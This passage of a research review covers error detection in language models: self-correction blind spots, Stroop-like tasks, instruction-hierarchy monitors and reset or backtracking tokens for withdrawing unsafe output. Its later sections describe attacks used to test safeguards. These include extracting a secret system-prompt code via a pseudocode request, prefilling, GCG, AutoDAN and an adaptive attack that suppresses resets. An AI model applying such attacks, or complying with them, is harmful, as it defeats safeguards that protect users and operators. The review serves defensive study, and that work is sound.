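The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own turn rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 36.3% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 55.6% when it is in the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it was 97%.

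Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct these errors but did not do so without the prompt. However, the benchmark contains only faulty answers, and Theron's results suggest that the same word would make models abandon some correct answers.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several widely used fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no expressions such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected more errors in their own turn than in the user's.

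The difference also appears in the hidden states. For one Llama and one Qwen model, Tsui computed the average difference between the hidden states in the two versions. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own turn led to more corrections, even on problems unlike those Tsui used to compute it. "Wait" barely moves the hidden states along this direction, so it must work by a different mechanism.

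Some of the blind spot may arise because models are expected to reply to a user's false statement but not to their own finished answer. Inserted mistakes also differ from those models typically make. When Tsui presented as the user's the errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting an error as the user's therefore helps, but much less with natural errors than one might expect from the 64.5%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize most of the natural errors.

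### Going back to the first mistake

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models check complete solutions of their own. Their method, Thought-ICS, borrows from research on the anterior cingulate. On their reading of that research, the brain monitors errors at meaningful decision points, which are larger than the firing of single neurons and smaller than whole sequences of behaviour. The method turns this into a loop:

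1. Generate. The model writes its solution one thought at a time, where a thought is a single observation, calculation or deduction.
2. Verify. The model, or an outside source, judges whether the final answer is correct.
3. Locate. If the verdict is negative, the model looks for the first wrong thought.
4. Resample. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

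The loop repeats until the verifier accepts the answer or the attempts run out. The verdict comes from asking a question, and despite its origins, the loop does not measure conflict between competing responses.

Samanta and colleagues tested eight models on six sets of problems. With an *oracle*, a verifier with access to the right answer, the loop improved accuracy by 20% to 40%. The oracle ends the loop as soon as the answer is right, so repeated attempts would raise accuracy even if the model located errors at random. But locating errors accurately did seem to matter, because restarting from text without errors led to a correct answer two to four times as often as restarting from text that still contained the first mistake. Some of that difference may arise because models locate errors more easily on problems that are easier for them.

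Without the oracle, the models rejected 68.3% of their wrong solutions but also 33.1% of their correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.9, between Gemma's 1.67 on trivia and the near-chance ratings in Theron's experiment. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 pools different models and problems. Still, it suggests that models judge reasoning better once it is complete, but not as well as they judge short factual answers.

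At this level of accuracy, the loop did more harm than good. It made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one, and varying how many were needed to reject an answer, did not change this. Much of the harm occurred in runs that ended without the model accepting any solution. When Samanta and colleagues restored the original answer in those runs, the loop corrected more than it spoiled.

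### Telling intended words from unintended ones

In the comparator account of human error detection, the brain checks an action against a stored intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest match in language models, an experiment that Anthropic first published in 2025. A Claude model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. The researchers replaced its reply with a random word and asked, in the next turn, whether it had meant to say that. Models typically answered that the word was an accident.

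A model could give this answer by rereading the sentence and finding that the word did not fit. To test for this, the researchers added a vector representing the random word to the model's hidden states at a point before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up reasons for having chosen it. Adding the vector later, during the question about the reply, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends at least partly on what it had represented before the word, as a comparator would require. The vector may have changed how the model understood the sentence instead of creating an intention, although the researchers checked that the model could still copy the sentence.

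Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found two kinds of comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. One is automatic and concerns single tokens. The hidden states carry a measure of *surprise*,

S = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave the latest token before it appeared. When a token is more surprising than the model's predictions implied, the next prediction becomes less certain. Strengthening the surprise signal artificially has the same effect.

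Surprise has the same limitation as first-order confidence. In the Australian example, "Sydney" has a surprise of −log 0.5, or 0.69, while the correct answer would have had 0.92. Surprise can mark words that someone else inserted or an unlikely word picked by random sampling, but not an error to which the model gave the highest probability.

The other comparison involves a stored intention. Given a request such as "Think of a food", the model usually settles on a topic before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey made the answer begin with a different topic, such as haggis, then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning. In five subject areas, the probability of a "yes" was between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored information about the request with what it stores for a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and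 to 0.16 in the fifth.

This replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model seems to compare the intention with the text only when it has to report whether they match. The surprise signal did not contribute to that verdict. To monitor itself, the model would have to make this comparison all the time and act on the result. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that even in newer models, recognising inserted text is partly separate from resisting it.

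In related experiments, researchers disturb a model's hidden states directly and test whether it notices. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify what. This resembles a conflict monitor, which passes on a single number. Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that such detection produces no false alarms and comes largely from post-training. But a model that compares its output with its intention can't detect that the intention was wrong, so it wouldn't notice the error in answering "Sydney" if that was what it meant to say.

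### Whether correct processing continues after an error

The conflict account requires correct processing to continue after the mistake, and in a language model each new token is also conditioned on the mistake.

When Theron left the confidence figures as the models had written them, between 3.0% and 21.4% of continuations from a wrong step still reached the right answer. But mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and had them keep a running total by adding the number for one word per turn. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited mistake did not count against it.

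The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it. In simple choice tasks, by contrast, people respond more slowly and more accurately after an error. Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, which fits Tsui's finding that they have little or no blind spot.

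A more direct test is to have the model choose the same word again after the error. Ordinary language models never do this, but *diffusion language models* can. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in gradually. The software can blank out a word again, and the model then refills it with the rest of the text in view. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one that had learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, in which every cell has exactly one correct digit. A probe on the model's hidden states separated wrong digits from right ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's own confidence. The probe also ranked wrong cells above right ones within the same puzzle, so it was detecting particular errors and not just hard puzzles.

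Oh and colleagues then blanked out one wrong digit and kept everything else. On average, the model gave the same wrong digit a probability of 0.869. When they waited sixteen steps before blanking it out, the average was 0.962.

If we put these numbers into the energy formula of Botvinick and colleagues, with probabilities in place of activations, conflict is at most 2 × 0.869 × 0.131 = 0.23 at first and 2 × 0.962 × 0.038 = 0.07 later, even if all the remaining probability belongs to the correct digit. The limit falls because the wrong digit gains strength as the text around it fills in, whereas conflict in the flanker model rises after a mistake because the correct response recovers. Ordinary language models may behave differently, since they can't revise a word after seeing what follows it. But if their errors also gain strength, a monitor that measured competition between outputs would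 detect less and less conflict, while a probe could still detect the error from the hidden states.

Oh and colleagues found that a model repaired few of its failed puzzles even when it was shown exactly where the errors were. When they let it rewrite every wrong cell of the answer in 77 failed puzzles, it repaired 6. When they also let it rewrite part of the reasoning before the answer, it repaired 13 using the best single amount for all puzzles, and 15 when they used the correct solution to choose the best amount for each puzzle. They concluded that a model has to rewrite the context along with the error. In their method, a small trained addition to the model scores the text after every block of 32 tokens. If the score is low, the model writes four alternatives to the whole block, and the method keeps the best-scoring version. This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and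 coding problems from 35.3% to 43.4%. On school mathematics, 114 of the 154 repairs began in the first block, before the model had written anything that relied on the mistake.

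## How models handle competing cues, with and without a monitoring module

Researchers have given language models versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks, two tasks that Botvinick and colleagues used to test their theory of conflict monitoring. These models had no built-in conflict monitor, so the results show how well ordinary training prepares a model to handle conflicting cues. Other researchers have added a monitoring step to a model and measured its effect.

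### Stroop and flanker tasks without a monitor

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 54 open models with published data from people on written versions of 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task, a written colour label stands in for the ink, and the model has to report the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Most of the models' errors on incongruent trials came from answering with the word itself, which they did 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

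On average, conflict raised the models' error rate by 32 percentage points more than it raised people's. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the difference was 4.3 points, though with so few models, the true difference could be zero. Across all 54 models, however, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between model size and interference from conflict.

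The comparison with people is loose. Unlike the original task, the written version has no time pressure and both of its cues are words, so a model may simply be reporting the wrong item from its prompt. Success on congruent trials doesn't rule this out, because the word and the label are the same in those trials.

On the flanker task, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But many of the models could not do even the congruent trials. In the 18 that performed above chance on those, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did in people. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested six open models on letter strings with two possible answers in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. The models were almost perfect on congruent strings but only 40% to 60% accurate on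 incongruent ones. The researchers noted that the models may have had trouble identifying the middle letter.

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do the Stroop task with real colours. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them on Stroop, flanker and related tasks. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent trials to 56.7% on incongruent ones, and the drop was smaller in larger models. Older neural-network models of the Stroop task had hand-built units that directed processing towards the relevant cue. Vision-language models have no such units, so Wang and colleagues conclude that cognitive control may not require specialised modules.

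Their results show that conflict handling can improve without developers building a monitoring module, though behavioural tests can't rule out that training produced one. Greater size didn't fully solve the problem, since in harder versions of the task with a second conflict, the larger models performed above chance on congruent trials but below chance on incongruent ones.

Some of the interference arises before a model starts to answer. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. When an image showed a colour word in a different colour of ink, CLIP chose the caption with the right ink colour only about 20% of the time, compared with about 78% when scrambled letters replaced the word. CLIP can therefore represent the ink colour, but a readable colour word overrides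 it. CLIP's image vectors also separate words more clearly than ink colours, and steering along word directions changed its choices much more reliably than steering along colour directions. A system like this would need a way to strengthen the weaker cue as well as detect the conflict.

### Interference behind correct answers

Accuracy can hide interference, because a model may give the right answer while a wrong one gains probability. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The new definition favours "forest", but the usual meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". For each prompt, Wang computed the margin

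S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and defined interference as the margin in the control prompt minus the margin in the conflict prompt. In one small Gemma model, the margins were 16.78 and 8.03, so interference was 8.75. "Forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control prompt and about 3,000 times as probable in the conflict prompt. Either way, the model strongly prefers the right answer. Average interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested.

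A monitor based on the energy formula of Botvinick and colleagues would hardly register this. Even if "forest" and "hospital" shared all the probability in the conflict prompt, the energy would be only 2 × 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.0006. Missing it would be harmless here because there is no error to correct. But the low energy shows that outputs can barely compete even when a misleading association has had a large effect.

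Wang also examined what restores the margin in five small models, using prompts that define a word as its opposite. Copying hidden states from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later mention of the word) recovered 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Recovery fell when the hidden state for the new meaning came from a different item. The familiar answer still became less probable, but the correct one lost far more support, so suppressing the wrong answer was not enough to restore the margin.

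### Conflict adaptation without a known monitor

The conflict theory attributes conflict adaptation in people to a monitor. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) looked for the same pattern in 13 open models. Each image contained two colour words in coloured type, and the model had to name the two ink colours in order. Twelve models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word was incongruent than when it was congruent. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, was 100% accurate in every condition, so the task was probably too easy for it to show a benefit.

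The two words never shared a colour, either as text or as ink, which avoided the repetitions that complicated early experiments with people. But Hu's criterion uses only incongruent second words, while the usual human score also subtracts any change on congruent ones. If an incongruent first word made every second answer more probable, that would therefore count as adaptation under Hu's criterion.

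Hu also points out that conflict may simply clarify the task. The model has already named the first colour when it comes to the second. If the first word was RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink, and the model can continue the same way. If the ink was red, the answer "red" fits both naming the ink and reading the word. Conflict would therefore improve the second answer even if the model didn't measure it.

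Explicit instructions like Hu's do not always determine how a model responds. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour correctly on 60.0% of incongruent images when asked for it in one short question, but on only 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Across a wider set of prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. If wording affects accuracy this much, a worked example in the model's own reply could easily affect it too.

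Hu then looked inside InternVL 3.5 4B for the source of the effect. A tool called a *transcoder* breaks a layer's activity into many *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when both words were incongruent than when only the second was. Setting these features to zero had little effect on congruent second words but caused many more errors on incongruent ones:

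| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word, features intact | Errors with the features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The model clearly needs these features to answer correctly under conflict, but they aren't necessarily a conflict monitor, which would have to measure the conflict and cause something else to change. They might instead carry the ink colour or the instruction to report it. Without them, the model would then have to rely on the written word, which gives the right answer on congruent trials and the wrong one on incongruent trials. This would produce errors much like those in Hu's experiment.

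The error rates also count against the idea that these features pass a conflict signal from the first word to the second. If they did, removing them should have eliminated most of the benefit of an incongruent first word. Instead, the benefit grew from 15 percentage points to 38, although it shrank as a ratio. The features also respond in many unrelated contexts and have no clear interpretation. Without them, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests that removing them damaged the model more generally. Hu does not report the effect of removing other, equally active features. A more direct test would be to increase the features' activity after a congruent first word and see whether the model handled an incongruent second word better.

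### A planner with a separate monitor

Some researchers have added a monitor to a language model instead of looking for one inside it. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) addresses a failure in route planning. Models often propose moves between unconnected rooms, even though they can correctly identify the same moves as invalid when asked separately. The paper's system, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), makes this separate check a fixed part of planning. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Communications* as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (2025).

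MAP divides planning among six modules. In the main experiments, each is a separate instance of GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three examples. They work in a loop:

1. The Task Decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes two possible moves.
3. The Monitor checks the moves against the rules. If a move is invalid, it explains why, and the Actor proposes another.
4. The Predictor works out the position that each valid move would lead to.
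5. The Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from there. The system looks two moves ahead and picks the more promising branch.
6. The Orchestrator decides whether the goal has been reached.

Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor module to the anterior cingulate cortex, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, and the Task Decomposer and Orchestrator to the front of the prefrontal cortex.

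They used the Tower of Hanoi to test what each part contributes. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They replaced the disks and pegs with numbers in three lists to make GPT-4 less likely to rely on remembered solutions. The system had ten moves to solve each of 24 three-disk problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Invalid moves |
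|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the Task Decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor reduced the number of solved problems the most, and it was the only change that let invalid moves through. Part of that drop follows from the scoring, because a problem counts as solved only if the plan contains no invalid move. Removing look-ahead reduced the number almost as much, with a difference of only about one problem in 24.

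The Monitor also has little in common with the mechanism in Botvinick and colleagues' theory. It checks a proposed move against written rules and does not measure competition between responses, so two equally attractive legal moves would not trigger it. In this respect it resembles the verifier in Thought-ICS, but its job is easier because the rules and the current position fully determine whether a move is legal. No rules this simple determine, for example, whether a paragraph is harmful. When Mondal and colleagues examined six failed problems, they attributed the failures to the Task Decomposer, Actor and Evaluator and found no mistakes by the Monitor.

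MAP also uses a lot of computation, with about 43 model calls and 50,000 input tokens for each three-disk problem. The experiment shows that a separate check can supply something that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not do reliably on its own. But Mondal and colleagues did not test a version in which the Actor had to check its own moves, so the experiment does not establish that the check has to come from a separate module.

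### Conflicts between instructions

A more common kind of conflict is between instructions from different sources. Developers give a model standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which should take priority over what the user asks. Text from web pages, emails and other tool outputs ranks lowest. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studies how reasoning models fail to follow this order. A model may overlook an instruction, give priority to the wrong one, or reach the correct decision in its reasoning but write an answer that violates it.

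The last kind of failure most closely resembles a conflict between judgement and output. In one example, the system prompt contains a secret code that the answer must not include. The user asks for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning states that the code must not appear, but the answer translates all the instructions, including the secret code.

Kariyappa and Suh also found that models could detect conflicts that they did not act on. They told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, added some unrelated conversation, and then asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. Yet when asked separately whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, or whether its answer had violated one, it was almost always right.

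They used this ability to build two monitors, neither of which requires training. Both use the same model, with a separate question about the conversation:

- The *parallel input monitor* checks the latest message for conflicts while the model starts on its answer. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the unfinished answer, adds a warning after the message and starts again.
- The *sequential output monitor* waits for a complete draft. It judges whether the request conflicts with a higher-priority instruction and, separately, whether the draft violates one. If the draft does, the model rewrites it with the monitor's feedback.

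The table shows how often each monitor detected a conflict between the user's message and the system prompt, and how often it warned of one when the two were compatible. The format rules cover things like capital letters, word counts and forbidden words. The safety cases involve attempts to extract secrets or override protections.

| Model and type of rule | Input monitor: conflicts detected | Input monitor: unnecessary warnings | Output monitor: conflicts detected | Output monitor: unnecessary warnings |
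|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, format | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, format | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, format | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |

Performance depended on both the model and the question. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on safety rules, the input monitor's rates give a d′ of about 3.4 and the output monitor's about 1.4, although the same model did the judging. These values are somewhat inflated, because the count of unnecessary warnings excludes those that a second model considered defensible. An unnecessary warning from the output monitor also does less harm than the table might suggest, because the model rewrites a draft only if the monitor finds a violation in the draft itself.

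The monitors reduced accuracy only slightly in ordinary use. With Gemma, the share of compatible requests handled correctly fell from 98.4% to 97.9% with the input monitor and to 98.3% with the output monitor. The median response time rose by 17% with the input monitor, which runs while the model is answering, and by 48% with the output monitor.

Kariyappa and Suh report how much the monitors reduced violations, but not how often a detected conflict led to a compliant answer. The output monitor reduced violations of format rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. The input monitor helped less, but more than a fixed reminder to follow higher-priority instructions. That reminder involves no detection and still reduced violations sharply, so only part of the improvement comes from monitoring. Results on safety rules were more mixed. Many of Claude's failures remained because the output monitor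 accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

The monitors were less effective against an adaptive attacker. Another model had up to eight attempts to write a message that would make the target break a rule, and it saw the target's answer after each attempt. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%. Both monitors helped Claude less. The fixed reminder helped Gemma, made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude more vulnerable.

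The input monitor flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. The output monitor flagged far fewer, so many attacks succeeded because it did not flag the draft. Better detection would therefore help the output monitor, while the input monitor mainly needs a stronger response than a warning.

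## Training a model to withdraw its own unsafe output

Kariyappa and Suh's input monitor asks the model a separate question and discards its unfinished answer if the model reports a conflict. Developers can also train a model to discard its answer without this question. Zhang, Chi and colleagues did this with a special reset token in the Llama model that withdrew its "Sure,". They expected that recognising harm in text it had already started writing would be easier for a model than avoiding every harmful opening in advance.

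An earlier method gave models a backspace token, which deletes one token and can occur any number of times. The reset token deletes everything before it, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that a model would need it at most once per answer. This simplification let them use standard training methods.

### Teaching a model to reset

Many safety datasets contain a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻ to each request x. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses only the safe one, but Zhang, Chi and colleagues used both. They tried cutting the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged the text before the cut as unsafe. This opening, u, was usually shorter than the whole answer, so the model could learn to stop early.

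They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

L = −log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

averaged over the dataset. The first term trains the model to produce the reset token and then the safe answer when the unsafe opening is already there. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The unsafe opening appears only as context, to the right of the bar, so the model learns to react to it but not to write it.

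The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, with two kinds of pairs:

| Opening | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | The opening, a reset, then the safe answer | The whole unsafe answer |
| Safe | The whole safe answer | The opening, a reset, then the unsafe answer |

DPO depends on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Both answers in a pair share the same opening, so the opening's probability cancels out and training acts only on what follows. Training makes a reset after an unsafe opening more probable relative to continuing, and should make a reset after a safe opening less probable.

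However, the rejected answer in the second pair contains both a needless reset and harmful text after it. Training can lower that answer's probability by making harmful text after a reset less likely, without making the reset much rarer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention a cleaner pair, in which the needless reset leads to another safe answer, but they did not try it.

When the model is in use, the software looks for the reset token and returns only the text after it. The withdrawn text stays in the model's context while it writes the second answer, which may help it avoid repeating the fault.

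### Results on harmful requests

Zhang, Chi and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, because the released chat versions already had safety training. They trained them on 1,367 safety examples and 12,260 helpfulness examples, and trained control models on the same data without resets. All the models answered 1,033 harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama Guard 2 judged an answer unsafe and how often the models reset.

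| Training | Gemma: unsafe | Gemma: resets | Llama: unsafe | Llama: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, control | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| Supervised, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Supervised and DPO, control | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| Supervised and DPO, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, making it four times safer. The rate for the matching control model in the results table is 5.2%, which makes the trained Llama about three and a half times safer. The 6.1% is also Gemma's final figure. Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the unsafe openings and graded the answers, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to what this classifier labels as harmful.

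The benefit was larger when the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. With random sampling, the Llama control gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of requests, and the model with resets did so for 2.8%. With ten attempts at each request, the control produced at least one unsafe answer 66% of the time, and the model with resets did so 16% of the time. Helpfulness scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

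### Why imitation alone barely worked

After supervised training, the models almost never reset, so they had little chance to benefit from resetting. One likely reason is that the supervised loss never directly compares resetting with continuing. Suppose a model gives the reset token a probability of 0.3 and the next harmful word 0.5. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model continues with the harmful word. DPO raises the probability of resetting relative to that of continuing.

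Attacks on the models suggest another reason. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful opening more probable when added to the request, and AutoDAN rewrites existing jailbreak prompts. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which extends GCG by trying to keep the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at every token. The results for Llama were:

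| Attack | Control: attack succeeds | Supervised only: attack succeeds | Supervised only: resets | With DPO: attack succeeds | With DPO: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 25.2% | 66.7% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 81.0% | 5.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 60.5% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 74.0% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

With supervised training alone, Llama usually reset after an opening the attacker had written, but rarely when an attack led it to write the harmful text itself. The openings used in training came from a dataset rather than from the model, so Llama may have learned to react mainly to text like the dataset's.

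The AutoDAN results also show that a model can detect its unsafe output and still go on to produce a harmful answer. With DPO, Llama didn't reset in 15.5% of cases, yet the attack succeeded in 37.0%. So in at least 21.5% of cases, or about a quarter of its resets, the model reset and still gave a harmful answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that a provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal after every reset.

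### Needless resets

With DPO, Llama reset on about half of the harmful requests, although the control model gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of them. Unless the training made the first attempts much worse, most resets discarded text that would not have led to an unsafe answer. In one example from Zhang, Chi and colleagues, the model refused to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and refused again. In another, it wrote a film director's threats to an actor and never reset. The weakness of the second kind of training pair may explain the needless resets, since no pair penalised replacing one safe answer with another.

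An unnecessary reset only delays the response, provided that the second answer is as good as the first. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first usable token, and the system produced about 12% fewer usable tokens per second. In ordinary conversations, resets were so rare that output speed hardly changed.

Developers can make resets rarer by adding a negative number b, called a *logit bias*, to the reset token's score before the software converts scores to probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a reset by eᵇ. With b = −5, a reset probability of 0.99 falls to 0.40, but a probability of 0.9999 falls only to 0.985. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that this bias removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, so most of the useful resets must have been very probable. With b = −20, the rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the control's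 5.2%. Either the model still reset sometimes or the training had also made its first attempts safer.

### Replacing only the faulty passage

A full reset is wasteful if a model has written pages of working code with one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the faulty passage. The model emits a backtrack token, copies out the passage, emits a replace token, writes a new version and continues. Each safety policy has its own tokens, so a developer can make corrections for one policy less frequent without affecting the others. For example, a medical researcher might switch off the policy against giving medical information.

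To create training data, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions with answers that turn harmful partway, along with corrections. They then tested models on 100 answers that began helpfully and had just started a toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases before training and 9% after. A version that they describe as using resets did so in 45%.

The comparison with resets has two weaknesses. For the reset version, Sel, Li and colleagues cite the method of Qi and colleagues, whose training examples switch to a refusal without deleting anything, so the result may be weak evidence about the reset token. The test also closely matched BSAFE's training data.

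BSAFE hardly changed scores on two mathematics benchmarks, but it made answers to ordinary chat requests much worse. In a follow-up from an overlapping team, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model compare a standard model's answers with those of a BSAFE-trained one. It chose the standard model's answers by 71.8% to 28.2%. They attribute this to generic, low-quality answers in the training data.

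BSAFE's backtracking tokens can also help preserve safety when a developer fine-tunes a model. Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples. Wherever the original model gave these tokens a combined probability above 1%, they trained the new model to keep those probabilities instead of learning the harmful text. Prefilling attacks on one benchmark then succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% when they protected only the first few tokens of each answer. This helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but someone who has the model's weights can leave the protection out.

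### Learning from the model's own violations

The follow-up by Sel, Keshava and colleagues changed the command, the training data and the training method. The model now outputs one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. It doesn't have to copy the faulty passage, which saves about 73 tokens per correction. As with the reset token, the software deletes the passage only from the output, so it stays in the model's context.

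The supervised training data consisted of safe answers from a capable model with harmful passages inserted. The original answer shows where the harmful passage begins and how the text should continue. The paper's formula leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since this would teach the model to delete text before anything had gone wrong. Models trained on this data almost matched a standard model on chat requests, winning 49.4% of comparisons.

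Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote its own answers, and another language model, the critic, looked for violations and checked whether any backtracking was justified. The rewards were:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no backtracking | +1 |
| A violation and no backtracking | −1 |
| Needless backtracking | −0.5 |
| Justified backtracking, then a safe and useful continuation | +1 |
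| Justified backtracking, then an unsafe or poor continuation | −0.2 |

If any correction would succeed, backtracking has the higher expected reward when the probability q that a passage is a violation exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The expected reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for backtracking and (1 − q) − q for leaving the passage alone. A violation that the model withdraws and repairs receives the same reward as an answer that never contained one, so the model is rewarded for avoiding violations in the first place only to the extent that repairs might fail.

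The researchers tested five Gemma and Llama models on two kinds of attack:

| Training | Harmful passage inserted mid-answer: attack succeeds | Harmful request, model writes the whole answer: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Supervised backtracking | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Supervised backtracking and reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training was enough to teach the models to withdraw inserted passages, but they needed reinforcement learning to withdraw violations they had written themselves. The reset experiments showed a similar gap after supervised training alone.

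Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained model to see how much it relied on backtracking. Harmful requests then succeeded 18% of the time, up from 1%, compared with 24% for the standard model. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised the rate from 1% to 7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from withdrawing text during use, although a model that relies on these tokens may behave unusually without them.

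Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by less than half a point. A critic that was right 82% of the time, instead of about 98%, still produced models with success rates of 2% to 4%. But Sel, Keshava and colleagues do not report how often their models backtracked needlessly, and the benchmarks contain few requests that might trigger this.

### Recovering during the reasoning

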